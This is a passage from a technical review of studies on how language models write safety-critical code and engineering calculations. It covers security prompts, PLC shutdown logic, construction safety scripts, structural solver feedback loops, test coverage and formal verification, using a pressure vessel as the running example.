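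Strong models were also good at repairing faults that someone else had found. Mahmud and colleagues gave all ten models the same 265 unsafe solutions written by the local models, each with the requirement and a report that the code had failed its test. A repair succeeded only if the program survived every crash in both modes and never repeated its work. The hosted models repaired 85% to 98% of the solutions on the first attempt and 95% to 99% within two rounds, while the best local model repaired 61% within two rounds. Between 13% and 34% of the local models' repairs introduced a new kind of failure, compared with 0% to 7% for the hosted models. Describing the crash that had caused the failure raised the success rate by only about three percentage points over reporting the failure alone.

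With repair rates this high, the main limit is how well the test detects faults. A team can discard the few programs that a strong model fails to repair, but only if the test has identified them. A program that is safe by accident passes a default-mode test and never reaches the repair stage. The 265 solutions also came from weaker models, and a strong model may have more trouble repairing faults that remain in its own code after it tried to avoid them.

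### Security instructions

Researchers have tested prompts for security far more often than prompts for safety. The security prompts are meant to prevent vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Reported reductions in vulnerabilities from adding a security instruction range from almost none to about half.

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, April 2026) reports the smallest effect. Five models were given 50 programming tasks, with and without a system prompt that told them to apply security best practices, guard against integer overflow and write production-ready code. With the prompt, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8% (from 162 to 152 of 250). Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not change, and Llama 3.3 70B got two points worse. Memory faults were about as common with the prompt as without it, although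 it mentioned integer overflow, their usual cause.

Blain and Noiseux's experiment is a weak basis for generalizing their conclusion that security instructions are insufficient. The models are now old, and a difference of two percentage points for a single model is one program out of 50. The detector, COBALT, is also their own company's product. It uses a solver to look for a number that would make a calculation overflow. Finding one proves that the overflow is possible, but not that any user could supply that number. The solver confirmed 90 of the original 162 findings, and the rest were matches with suspicious patterns.

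Other studies found much larger gains. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches for better system prompts automatically. It finds harmless-looking tasks on which a model tends to write vulnerable Python code, then generates many variations of them. An optimiser tests a system prompt on these tasks, uses a model to analyse the failures and revise the prompt, and repeats. On new tasks of the same kind, the resulting prompts cut the vulnerability rate by up to 48% with little effect on functional test results. Without these prompts, models asked for secure code still wrote vulnerable programs 23% of the time, though this rate is high partly because the researchers selected tasks that provoke vulnerabilities.

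Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, added security guidance to the prompts for eight models. They report that it reduced vulnerabilities by 37% to 45%, but do not specify whether these figures are relative or in percentage points. The guidance was least effective when the requested function conflicted with security, as when a user wants to switch off certificate checks. In such cases, up to 19% of programs went from secure to vulnerable. Some of these changes probably happened by chance, because the models wrote a new program each time. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites earlier work in which a short security prefix cut GPT-4o's vulnerabilities by up to 56%.

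### Why the security results differ

Part of the spread comes from differences in the models' strength. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had 11 models write programs for 392 backend tasks and then attacked the programs. Attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs, and even the best model produced code that was both correct and secure only 35% of the time. According to Mahmud and colleagues, a security reminder in this benchmark most helped reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their own results are consistent with this. After the request for crash safety, Gemma 4 left 2% of its code unsafe with reasoning switched on and 13% with it switched off.

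*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) likewise finds that newer models write more secure code and that compact models usually do worse than flagship ones. But no model family has closed the gap between code that works and code that is also secure, and the newest proprietary models got worse on some memory and integer faults. Model strength also cannot fully explain the differences in results, because GPT-4o had both the smallest and the largest improvements. Its vulnerability rate fell from 66% to 58% in Blain and Noiseux's test, a relative reduction of 12%, compared with up to 56% in the earlier work.

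The wording of the security instruction also matters. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested several instructions on 1,126 requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT. Telling a model to act as a security researcher did not reliably help, but listing the faults a scanner had found gave the best results for most models. The score measures the average severity of the vulnerabilities, not their number. The "secure" prompt that Einstein and colleagues used for comparison is mostly a reminder that the model is writing production code, similar to the sentence that did little for crash safety.

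A precise task description helps even when it does not mention security. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 165 tasks written at four levels of precision, from a complete specification to a vague and partly contradictory one. Faults in handling errors and exceptional conditions appeared in 23% of working programs with the most precise prompts and 59% with the vaguest. Faults in access control rose from 14% to 50%. The error-handling result matters more for the vessel, because a lost sensor signal is an exceptional condition that a vague prompt leaves the model to handle.

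Finally, the studies used different methods to detect faults. Semgrep, a scanner that looks for known patterns, flagged 6.4% of the programs in Blain and Noiseux's baseline test, whereas COBALT flagged 64.8% of the same programs. Einstein and colleagues used Semgrep both to improve their prompts and to score them, so the optimised prompts may have removed only the faults that Semgrep recognises. Vero and colleagues' benchmark tests programs by attacking them. A successful attack is stronger evidence of a real vulnerability than a scanner warning, but a program that resists the known attacks may still have other weaknesses.

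### From security to safety

Unsafe programs resemble insecure ones in that both usually do their normal job and so pass functional tests. Models also often fail to avoid faults that they can recognise. When Blain and Noiseux asked models to review their own vulnerable programs, the models identified the problem in 70 of 89 cases. Like security prompts, safety prompts will therefore probably help strong models more than weak ones, and work better when they name a danger than when they ask for quality.

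The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Security experts have catalogued the common vulnerabilities, which recur in all kinds of programs, so the same system prompt and scanner can cover them each time. Hazards depend more on the particular plant, for instance on whether a vessel's inlet also supplies coolant.

Even within security, prompts help less with design faults. The optimised prompts from Einstein and colleagues reduced almost every type of vulnerability, but not missing authentication, where a program never checks who is using it. The researchers suspect that authentication depends on higher-level decisions than a single file of code can capture. A missing shutdown is the same sort of fault. The same fault rate also carries a different risk in security than in accidents, because attackers search for the rare input that triggers a fault, whereas in an accident the trigger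 usually arises by chance.

### Programs for industrial controllers

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors and operates equipment such as motors and valves. It works in repeated scans, which may be only 10 milliseconds apart. In each scan, it reads its inputs, runs its program once and updates its outputs. Engineers often write the program in Structured Text, a language that resembles Pascal. The core of the vessel's shutdown might look like this:

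```
VAR
  votes     : INT;   (* sensors that read high or have lost their signal *)
  reset     : BOOL;  (* true for one scan when someone presses reset *)
  tripped   : BOOL;  (* true while the shutdown is active *)
  openValve : BOOL;  (* power to the inlet valve *)
END_VAR

IF votes >= 2 THEN
  tripped := TRUE;
ELSIF reset THEN
  tripped := FALSE;
END_IF;
openValve := NOT tripped;
```

Another part of the program counts the votes. At two votes, `tripped` becomes true and the last line closes the valve by cutting its power. The controller keeps the value of `tripped` between scans, so the valve stays closed when the pressure falls. It reopens only when someone presses reset while there are fewer than two votes.

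The order of the lines matters because each line can use values that earlier lines have just changed. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-4o program that should have moved values along a row of four memory cells, one step per scan. The program updated the cells in the wrong order, so a new value passed through all four in a single scan. A later reset cleared the cells, so a tester who checked only the final state would have missed the error.

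### Code that compiles and code that behaves safely

Some research on prompts for PLCs measures only whether the code compiles, that is, whether the manufacturer's software can translate it into a form the controller can run. In *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025) put the rules of Mitsubishi Electric's version of Structured Text into the prompt, along with relevant passages from its manuals. The share of programs that compiled rose from 38% to 73% for GPT-4.1 and from 56% to 87% for GPT-5. This saves engineers a lot of work, but a program can compile and still open the valve when it should close it.

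*Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* compares 21 prompting techniques on 25 tasks. Its structured prompts more than doubled the safety compliance score, and prompt structure mattered more than the choice of model. The scores came from textual comparison and from assessments of the code by models and experts, without any run-time testing. They are therefore evidence that the programs looked more compliant, which is weaker than evidence from testing how the programs run.

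Chen and colleagues ran model-written programs for 301 tasks and compared their outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. Across eight models and four generation methods, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. Adding planning and compiler feedback raised the compilation rate from 85% to 91% but left correct behaviour at about 74%. Another method, which generated five candidates and chose among them using tests the model had written beforehand, raised correct behaviour to 83%.

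Of the 157 programs that ran but behaved wrongly, 27% updated an output incorrectly, 22% had errors in arithmetic or limits, 16% had errors in timing or order, and 10% mishandled resets or priorities. Such faults could plausibly occur in a shutdown. Checking only the final state would have missed 98 of the 157. Programs for larger tasks were also less likely to behave correctly, which is another reason to have the model draft small pieces. The rate of correct behaviour fell from 87% for tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines to 49% for those with more than 80.

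None of these tests includes the equipment that the program controls. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, connected generated programs to a simulated plant whose sensors respond to what the program does. They used 100 tasks under 473 operating conditions, and recorded separately whether a program completed its task and whether it broke a safety constraint. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

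| Tasks | Completed | Broke a safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Motion control, easy | 73.3% | 1.7% |
| Motion control, medium | 75.6% | 7.1% |
| Motion control, hard | 16.0% | 65.1% |
| Material handling, easy | 97.8% | 0% |
| Material handling, medium | 93.1% | 1.8% |
| Material handling, hard | 27.9% | 32.2% |

In the hard tasks, independent jobs share equipment or space, so one must not start until another has freed what it needs. The model violated the safety constraints even though the task descriptions stated them. The tasks were feasible, since the researchers' own programs completed all of them without a violation. Models newer than GPT-5.5 may do better, and Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated plant with real equipment.

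One example of the problem is a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then lifts. If the gripper takes longer than the programmed wait, even if it closes within its permitted time, the lift rises without the workpiece. The system prompt warned that a command does not prove the physical action has finished. No version without the warning was tested, so the number of such faults it prevented is unknown.

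Methods that add automatic checking brought no consistent improvement. In one case, a program and its formal checks were generated from the same requirements, and both contained the same misinterpretation of a sensor. The program passed the checks but could never release a workpiece. Only the simulated plant exposed this common-mode failure.

The vessel's shutdown is most like the easy tasks, since it has one function and one valve. On the easy tasks, GPT-5.5 broke a constraint in 1.7% of motion cases and in none of the material-handling cases. But the material-handling result comes from only 45 programs, three for each of 15 tasks. Even if those were independent trials, the true fault rate could be up to about 7% by the rule of three.

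### A shutdown lost in a power cut

The vessel program above contains a silent fault. A true-or-false variable starts as false unless the program specifies otherwise. Suppose high pressure triggers the shutdown and the pressure then falls. While the operators are looking for the cause, the site briefly loses power. If the controller clears its memory, `tripped` is false when it restarts. Fewer than two votes remain, so the program opens the valve although nobody has pressed reset. This breaks rule 7 of the system prompt and could injure someone who has started work on the vessel.

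An ordinary test would not reveal the fault. The valve would close when the tester raised two readings, stay closed when the tester lowered them, and open when the tester pressed reset. Even a test with a power cut might not reveal it, because some controllers, depending on their configuration, keep such variables in memory when the power fails, so the shutdown would still be active after the restart. Like the refund in the default database mode, the program would be safe by accident until someone installed it on a controller that clears its memory.

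Declaring the variable as `tripped : BOOL := TRUE;` corrects the fault, because a controller with cleared memory then starts with the shutdown active. An engineer who foresees the problem can add a rule to the prompt that a restart must never cancel a shutdown, and state whether the controller keeps its memory. The crash experiments suggest that a strong model would usually follow such a rule, although they did not include shutdown logic. Even without foreseeing the problem, an engineer can find it by cutting the power at each step of the test, once with the memory kept and once with it cleared.

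## Structures, machines and safety calculations

An engineer has to calculate how thick a vessel's steel wall must be before anyone writes its shutdown logic. On a building site, someone has to work out whether a scaffold plank will hold two people. A mistake in such a calculation usually produces a wrong number without stopping the program from running.

### Safety calculators for building sites

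In "vibe coding", people describe a program in everyday language and use the code a model writes without reading it. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) simulated construction staff making safety calculators this way. A language model wrote 150 requests, 50 each in the voice of a safety manager, a foreman and a worker. The safety manager's requests cited regulations from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. The foreman's were hurried and informal, and the worker's left out figures the calculation needed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered every request with a Python script, for a total of 450.

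Of these scripts, 384 (85%) ran without an error. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then examined each script's code and output. A script counted as a silent failure if it ran but used a wrong formula, safety factor or legal threshold. There were 174 silent failures, 45% of the scripts that ran. GPT-4o mini's scripts ran most often (95%) but also had the highest share of silent failures (56%).

In one case, a foreman wanted to know whether some scaffold planks would hold two workers. The script assumed that each worker weighed 180 pounds and that a plank could carry 500. It compared the workers' combined weight of 360 pounds with 500 and printed that the planks were safe. The regulation requires scaffolds to support four times the intended load, so these planks would have to support 1,440 pounds.

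Another script gave the right answer by luck. It rejected a guardrail that could withstand 500 newtons because it assumed a 70-kilogram worker, whose full weight would put 687 newtons on the rail. The regulation requires 890 newtons regardless of the worker's weight. The same script would have approved the guardrail for a worker under about 51 kilograms, so a single correct answer is weak evidence that a calculator works.

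Citing the regulation did not always help either. One of the safety manager's requests gave the number of the clause on trench protection but not its text. The clause requires a protective system in any trench at least five feet deep unless the trench lies entirely in stable rock. The script applied a ten-foot threshold, which does not appear in the clause, and cleared a ten-foot trench for entry. Rule-grounded prompting, which worked in the machinery tests, would have included the text.

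The 45% is a rough figure. The judging model had no copy of the regulations and relied on what it had learned in training. Two software developers graded 90 of the scripts and agreed closely with it, but they were not safety specialists, so they and the model could have made the same mistake about the law. The three models tested were small or old by late-2026 standards. Uddin chose them because they resemble the free assistants a foreman would have on a phone. A current flagship model would probably do better, though the study can't show by how much.

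### An invented lanyard length

All three models had the same system prompt, which prohibited scripts that request user input and told the models to "hardcode realistic test variables" wherever information was missing. Uddin needed this rule because a test program ran the scripts unattended. The models violated the ban on input in only one of 450 scripts, so their dangerous errors had little to do with disobeying the prompt.

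Scripts relied on invented site data in 65% of the safety manager's cases, 82% of the foreman's and 87% of the worker's. The system prompt told the models to invent data, so these rates do not measure how often models do so unprompted. The differences between the three voices are more informative because the instruction was the same for all three. These differences are probably due more to missing information than to informal language, but the requests varied in both at once.

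Uddin mentions a worker who asks for a fall-clearance calculator and forgets to give the length of the lanyard, the strap that connects a harness to its anchor. The calculation is a simple sum. The anchor's height above the floor must be at least

lanyard length + stretch of the shock absorber + distance from the harness ring to the feet + safety margin.

Suppose that the last three terms are 1.1, 1.5 and 0.6 metres (illustrative figures only) and that the anchor is 4.2 metres above a concrete slab. If the model invents a lanyard length of 0.9 metres, the sum is 4.1 metres and the script prints "SAFE". If the real lanyard is 1.8 metres, the sum is 5.0 metres. Even without the 0.6-metre margin, it is 4.4 metres, so the worker would hit the slab before the absorber had finished stopping the fall. The formula and arithmetic are correct, but "SAFE" doesn't show that the model guessed the lanyard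 length.

A better instruction could address this fault by requiring the script to show every assumed value beside its verdict and to give no verdict without a lanyard length. Uddin did not test this. Such an instruction would not have corrected the scaffold script, which would still have compared the load with the plank's strength without applying the factor of four.

### Designs that a simulator scores

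*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models much more complete requests. Its benchmark, EngDesign, contains 101 design tasks in nine fields: operating systems, computer architecture, control, mechanical systems, structures, digital hardware, analog chips, robotics and signal processing. A language model and human reviewers screened each task for missing information, and each task had a reference design that met all the requirements. Missing information should therefore explain few of the failures.

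Simulators and other test programs score the designs. For a temperature controller, they might measure how quickly the temperature settles and how far it overshoots. A design passes only if it meets every requirement. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed in 34% of attempts, and GPT-4o in 16%. The highest pass rate was 50% for structures and 29% for mechanical systems, and no model passed any analog chip task. Results also varied between attempts, with o3 passing all three attempts on only 61% of the tasks it passed at least once.

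Among the hand-labelled errors in three models' failed designs, between 55% and 67% were due to missing domain knowledge or violations of stated constraints. Arithmetic slips made up at most 9%, so giving these models a calculator would have fixed little. The task descriptions already contained the constraints that the models violated, which is a reason not to rely on the prompt.

Feedback helped much more. When a design failed, Guo and colleagues returned it to the model with the simulator's measurements and asked for a better one. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of a 71-task subset, although the analog chip tasks remained unsolved. A team can connect a model to a structural solver in the same way, but the loop can only correct faults that the solver measures.

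### Engineering benchmarks with newer models

The models tested in EngDesign are now well out of date, and later benchmarks use different tasks, so comparing scores does not show how much models have improved. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) contains 47 engineering tasks in which models revise their designs using simulator feedback. GPT-5.4 did best of the eight models tested, but the benchmark was not easy for any of them.

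*PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested current models as agents that could run simulations while they worked. Most of its 26 tasks concern optical devices, such as a chip that splits light into four channels by wavelength and is tuned with small heaters. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did best, each passing five tasks (19%).

Sixteen of the tasks left the form of the design open. GPT-6 Astra's designs for all 16 were valid, meaning they respected the physical and manufacturing limits, but only two came within 5% of their performance targets. Some targets may have been very demanding, since the experts' own reference designs had to be valid but did not have to meet every target. A valid design that misses its target may also be merely inefficient, so the misses alone don't show that the designs were dangerous. But where the target is itself a safety requirement,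 such as the closing time of a shutdown valve, missing it makes the design unsafe.

A model that reviewed records of the agents' work on open tasks found that Opus 5.5 had violated instructions or constraints in six of eight runs, and GPT-6 Astra in one of 11. It found that Gemini 4 Argon had not checked its design adequately in half of its runs. In one run, GLM 5.3 Flash discovered a sign error and calculated the corrected values, but kept using the old ones. An instruction to check the result would not have prevented this, because the agent had already checked it.

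### An expert role and a divided task

Engineers often begin a system prompt with a role, such as "You are an expert structural engineer". *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a role like this in tests on 20 building frames made of columns and beams. A "3-2-3" frame, for instance, has three adjacent bays of three, two and three storeys. The models had to write programs for OpenSees, an open-source package that calculates the forces in each member.

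Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly small open model, produced no working program in 200 attempts. The researchers did not test the model without the role, so the role may have helped or hurt slightly, but it clearly did not give the model the skill it lacked. They corrected the syntax by hand to see what the model had tried to build, and found one frame with diagonal members nobody had requested and another with unconnected bays. GPT-4o also failed every time with the same prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs ran in 88.5% of attempts but were correct in only 37%.

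The researchers then divided the work among five agents, all using the same Llama model with different prompts. The agents read the problem, worked out the geometry, translated it into code, checked the structural model and added the loads. The system was correct in more than 80% of attempts on most frames, but in only 60% on the hardest.

Much of the knowledge came from rules that human experts had written into the geometry agent's prompt. One rule covers adding an upper storey to any bay after the first. If the bay to its left is at least as tall at that point, the new storey shares an existing corner and needs one new corner and two new members. Otherwise it needs two new corners and three new members. The checking agent also used ordinary Python functions to find duplicate points and members.

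The rules alone were not enough. In a further experiment, Geng and colleagues gave a single agent the same rules and code template but had it work out the geometry and write the code in one step. It failed all 30 attempts on three simple frames, whereas the divided system succeeded every time. The single agent's code ran but typically left out the corner needed where a storey rises above its neighbour. The prompt included the rule for that corner, and the same model followed the rule when it did not also have to write code.

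*Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on similar frames. Gemini 3 Pro produced correct OpenSees scripts in 79% of attempts, and every one of its scripts that ran was correct. GPT-5.2's scripts ran in 51% of attempts but were correct in only 18%, so almost two thirds of those that ran were wrong without producing an error.

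Both models scored zero with two commercial packages, SAP2000 and ETABS, because they did not know the exact file formats. GPT-5.2 often wrote the heading "LOAD PATTERNS" where SAP2000 accepts only "LOAD PATTERN DEFINITIONS". A system that divided the task among smaller open models, with each package's syntax and modelling steps in its prompts, scored 98% to 100% on all three packages. The test was narrow because every frame was rectangular and every description followed one template, but it shows that a prompt can make up for missing knowledge if someone can write that knowledge down.

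### Sorting the faults

A better prompt can fix a fault if the model has the necessary ability but fails to use it, or if the prompt's author can supply the missing fact. The table sorts the faults in engineering calculations on this basis.

| Fault | What a better prompt can do |
|---|---|
| Unstated assumption | Require a list of every assumed value |
| Missing unit | Require a unit for every quantity |
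| Unasked question | Tell the model to stop when data are missing or contradictory |
| Missing rule or file format | Include the exact text, if the author knows that it matters |
| Missing skill | Very little; dividing the task or changing the model may help |
| Wrong physical model | Name the right one, if the author has thought of it |

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested the effect of telling models to question their data. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had one solvable problem and one made impossible by a changed value or assumption, such as a test speed at which a turbine disk would already have burst. Models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve". The system prompt always gave the model the role of an expert mechanical engineer.

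Without being warned that a problem might be flawed, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected only three, although it solved 16 of the 30 valid ones. For nine of the pairs of valid and impossible problems, Yang and Wang then added an instruction to look for missing, contradictory or impossible data before solving. Across five Anthropic models, rejections of impossible problems rose from 18 to 43 out of 45, and no model rejected a valid problem.

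The true effect may be somewhat smaller or larger, because the two sets of runs were about a day and a half apart. Results can change a lot in that time even with the same prompt. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in a later one.

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 impossible problems in their first runs, although all 12 replies mentioned the flaw. In 11 of them, the model solved a corrected version of the problem and marked the original as "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would see the correction, but software that read only the status would pass the answer on.

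Yang and Wang also tried replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the model for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 12 under the old format, tested at about the same time. But three of the four models tested solved fewer valid problems, with Sonnet 5.5, for example, falling from 29 to 25. A team that changes a prompt to catch bad data should therefore also test the new prompt on sound data.

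None of this helps much when the model can't do the underlying mechanics. Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b solved none of the 25 harder problems in a separate set, even with the expert role. When Yang and Wang gave Haiku both the warning and the new answer format, it rejected four of nine impossible problems but also three of nine valid ones. Sonnet 5 made a subtler mistake with a beam resting on ground that can push up but not pull down. The other data implied that the beam's left end would lift by about 3.5 millimetres, but a gauge reading in the problem showed it moving down. Sonnet 5 missed this contradiction and took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed in contact.

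### The wrong formula for a vessel wall

A wrong physical model is hard to notice because every step of the calculation can be correct. Suppose that the 10-bar vessel is a long steel cylinder with a radius *r* of 0.5 metres. Internal pressure *p* stretches a wall of thickness *t* with a stress of

*pr*/*t*.

Ten bar is 1 megapascal. If the permitted stress in the steel is 100 megapascals, the wall must be 5 millimetres thick, before any allowance for welds or corrosion. A prompt that requires the model to state units would help expose a confusion between bar and megapascals, and one that requires it to state assumptions would reveal that the permitted stress depends on an assumed temperature.

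Now suppose the vessel contains steam, and the shutdown closes the inlet while the outlet is also closed. As the vessel cools, the steam condenses and leaves a near-vacuum, so the atmosphere presses inward with about 1 bar. The same formula gives a stress of 10 megapascals, a tenth of the steel's allowable stress, so the wall appears much stronger than necessary.

But a thin wall under outside pressure can buckle long before the steel reaches its permitted stress. For a long cylinder without stiffening rings, the textbook buckling pressure is

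*E*/(4(1 − *ν*²)) × (*t*/*r*)³,

where *E* is the stiffness of the steel, about 200,000 megapascals, and *ν* is about 0.3 and describes how much the steel narrows when stretched. The result is roughly 0.55 bar, so the vessel would collapse before the vacuum was complete.

An engineer who thinks of the vacuum can add a line about it to the prompt, and a strong model will probably know the formula. If the engineer doesn't think of it, they can only ask the model how else the vessel might fail, and the task becomes a hazard analysis again.

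## Checking designs with tests, simulators and proofs

A program that calculates the buckling pressure of every vessel wall will reject the 5-millimetre wall every time, whatever the prompt contained and however well the model justified its choice, because the program checks the finished design. Telling the model to consider buckling only makes a sound wall more likely. But a program without a buckling formula will pass the wall just as consistently, so a second check helps only if it measures something the first does not.

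Rejecting a design also leaves the team without one. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a benchmark of six checking layers around a language model, in which voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not recover accuracy. To get a better draft, somebody has to describe the fault to the model in enough detail for the model to correct it.

### A structural solver that sends back its findings

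Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, automated this exchange for beams, trusses and frames:

1. The model turns a request into a span, loads, a material and member sizes.
2. A program confirms that the structure has supports and loads, and shows the user a drawing to approve.
3. A finite-element solver, which divides the structure into small pieces and calculates how they deform together, finds the stresses and the sag.
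4. Another program compares the results with building-code limits. A simply supported beam, for instance, may sag by at most 1/250 of its span.
5. If the design exceeds a limit, the model learns by how much and what to change, for example that the sag is 21% too large and the section must get deeper. It then revises the design, for up to ten rounds.

A further stage has the model propose variants of a design and keeps the one with the best score for safety, economy and similar qualities.

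Luo and colleagues ran 44 cases ten times each. When the system sent violations back to the model, 98.6% of the designs met the limits. Without this loop, 56.8% did, whether the model worked from a single prompt, acted as one agent with all the tools, or shared the work among five agents. Access to a solver therefore made no measurable difference without the feedback.

The percentages depend on which cases were tested. Without the loop, every simply supported beam and cantilever met the limits, as did five of the nine continuous beams, but no truss or frame did, so a collection with more trusses would have had a lower pass rate without the loop. The model also ran at temperature zero and produced nearly the same first draft each time, so the 440 runs amount to far fewer independent trials.

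About six of the 440 runs still failed, all of them on frames. The loop could change member sizes and materials but not the layout, meaning the number and position of the columns and beams. For some frames, ten rounds of resizing were not enough. The system then stopped, listed the remaining violations and marked the design as failed. This is much safer than a silent failure because an engineer would know that the frame needed a new layout.

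The same program guided the repairs and judged the results, so the 98.6% figure measures compliance with that program's limits. The program covers only flat structures that deform in proportion to their load and spring back. A stress analysis like this would calculate a stress of 10 megapascals in the vessel wall under vacuum and pass it. The loop also cut material use by about 6% and lowered the average minimum safety factor from 10.4 to 6.7. That is still a large margin, but spare strength also protects against loads and kinds of failure that the solver leaves out, so engineers should set the minimum safety factor themselves.

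A solver also cannot tell that it has received the wrong structure. A simply supported beam of span *L* under an even load *w* per metre sags by

5*wL*⁴/(384*EI*),

where *E* is the stiffness of the material and *I* depends on the shape of the section. If the model records a 12-metre span as 6 metres, the calculated sag is a sixteenth of the true value. The permitted sag halves as well, so the beam looks eight times better than it is. One that seems to use half its allowance would really exceed the limit fourfold.

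Luo and colleagues included the drawing to catch such misreadings. In their experiments, though, a script approved the drawing, so the results do not show how often a person would notice a misreading. They also put rules in the system prompt for ambiguous, conflicting or missing data. The system handled 30 of 33 awkward requests properly, and all 33 after some fixes, but the second figure comes from the same requests that prompted the fixes.

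### Tests and the cases they leave out

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. Coverage is the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests execute. For the vessel's shutdown program, an ordinary test that raises two readings, lowers them and presses reset executes every line and branch.

If the program counted only high readings and ignored lost signals, the same three steps would still give 100% coverage, and the program would pass them all. Coverage measures only the code that exists, so it doesn't show that this program has no code to handle a broken wire. The test environment can also hide a fault, as the default database mode did for the refund program.

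An engineer can find the missing case by listing the inputs instead of the lines. Each of the three sensors reads low, reads high or is dead, and the vote depends only on how many are in each state, so there are ten combinations. The table gives the required result for each, assuming the shutdown is not already active.

| | 0 high | 1 high | 2 high | 3 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 dead** | stay open | stay open | close | close |
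| **1 dead** | stay open | close | close | – |
| **2 dead** | close | close | – | – |
| **3 dead** | close | – | – | – |

The program that ignores lost signals gets four of the ten wrong.

The table is only useful if its author understood the requirement. If a model treats zero current as zero pressure when it writes both the program and the tests, its test for two broken wires will require the valve to stay open. The faulty program will then pass a test that a correct program would fail.

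The share of drafts that are faulty but still pass is the fault rate multiplied by the chance that the tests contain the same mistake. If the program and the tests each contain the mistake in 2% of cases, independently, that share is 0.04%. If a single misreading causes the mistake in both, the share is close to 2%. Something like this happened in the simulated factory, where a program and its formal checks were based on the same misinterpretation of a sensor.

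The experiment with five candidate controller programs showed that model-written tests are still worth having. They can catch a program that departs from the model's interpretation of the task, for instance because of an arithmetic error. An engineer should supply the expected results for dangerous cases, which for the vessel means filling in ten cells.

Even the full table covers only one scan of the controller. Because the program remembers whether the shutdown is active, its behaviour also depends on earlier scans. Each scan has 54 possible inputs: 27 combinations of sensor states, each with reset pressed or not. Twenty scans take a fifth of a second and allow about 4 × 10³⁴ input sequences. A proof can cover all of these sequences, which are too many to test.

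### A shutdown that is proved and unsafe

A proof needs a property to prove. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains the notation of TLA+, a language for specifying systems. There, `[]P` means that P is true now and in every future state. With `=>` for "implies" and `~` for "not", an engineer might write the vessel's requirement as

`[](highs >= 2 => ~openValve)`

At the end of every scan, if at least two readings are above 9 bar, the valve has no power and is closed. The earlier shutdown program satisfies the property if `highs`, the number of high readings, replaces the count of votes:

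```
IF highs >= 2 THEN
  tripped := TRUE;
ELSIF reset THEN
  tripped := FALSE;
END_IF;
openValve := NOT tripped;
```

The proof has two short cases. If `highs` is at least 2, the first branch makes `tripped` true and the last line closes the valve. If `highs` is lower, the property imposes no requirement. Neither case depends on earlier scans, so the proof holds however long the controller runs.

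Now an accident cuts two of the three wires. The program mistakes both lost signals for low readings, so `highs` can never exceed 1 and the valve stays open. The property stays true throughout. The proof contains no error. Whoever wrote the property left out the loss of a signal. With `dead` for the number of lost signals, the property should have been

`[](highs + dead >= 2 => ~openValve)`

A checking tool would now reject the program and give a counterexample: no high readings, two dead sensors and an open valve.

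*ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes bounded model checking, which is one way to find such a counterexample. The tool writes out *k* steps of the program as one formula, adds the negation of the property and passes the result to a solver. Any solution is a set of inputs that breaks the property. If there is no solution, the property holds for *k* steps but may fail on the next. For example, a program might count its scans in a 16-bit number that overflows after 32,767 scans, or about five and a half minutes at 10 milliseconds each. A check of 100 scans covers only one second, so it misses the overflow. *k*-induction can extend the proof to any number of steps by also showing that *k* correct steps in a row always lead to another correct one.

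A proof can also rest on a false assumption about the controller. Wayne gives P' as the notation for "P is true in the next state". With `/\` for "and", the rule that only a reset may end a shutdown becomes

`[](tripped /\ ~reset' => tripped')`

The program also satisfies this property, as long as `tripped` keeps its value between scans. If a power cut clears the memory, that assumption fails and the valve reopens. Neither property mentions the pressure itself, and if all three sensors share a blocked pipe, they can agree on a wrong reading. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes four levels (the property, the specification, the implementation and reality) and treats the gap between each pair as a substantial difficulty.

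### FORGE and three robot controllers

FORGE, a system that Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built for safety-critical software, divides the work between people and a model, and the people write the requirements in structured everyday language. The researchers wrote 23 requirements for a small ground robot, 51 for a controller that keeps an underwater vehicle from colliding, and 81 for a robot that searches for gas leaks.

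Claude Opus 4.8 writes the controller in a restricted form of Java. Decisions must be nested in two levels, with the current mode on the outside and the priority of each transition on the inside, and every condition must have a name. The prompts also forbid several compact Java constructions that the next program in the chain could not translate. The prompts serve largely to make the output checkable, and another program rejects code that breaks the rules.

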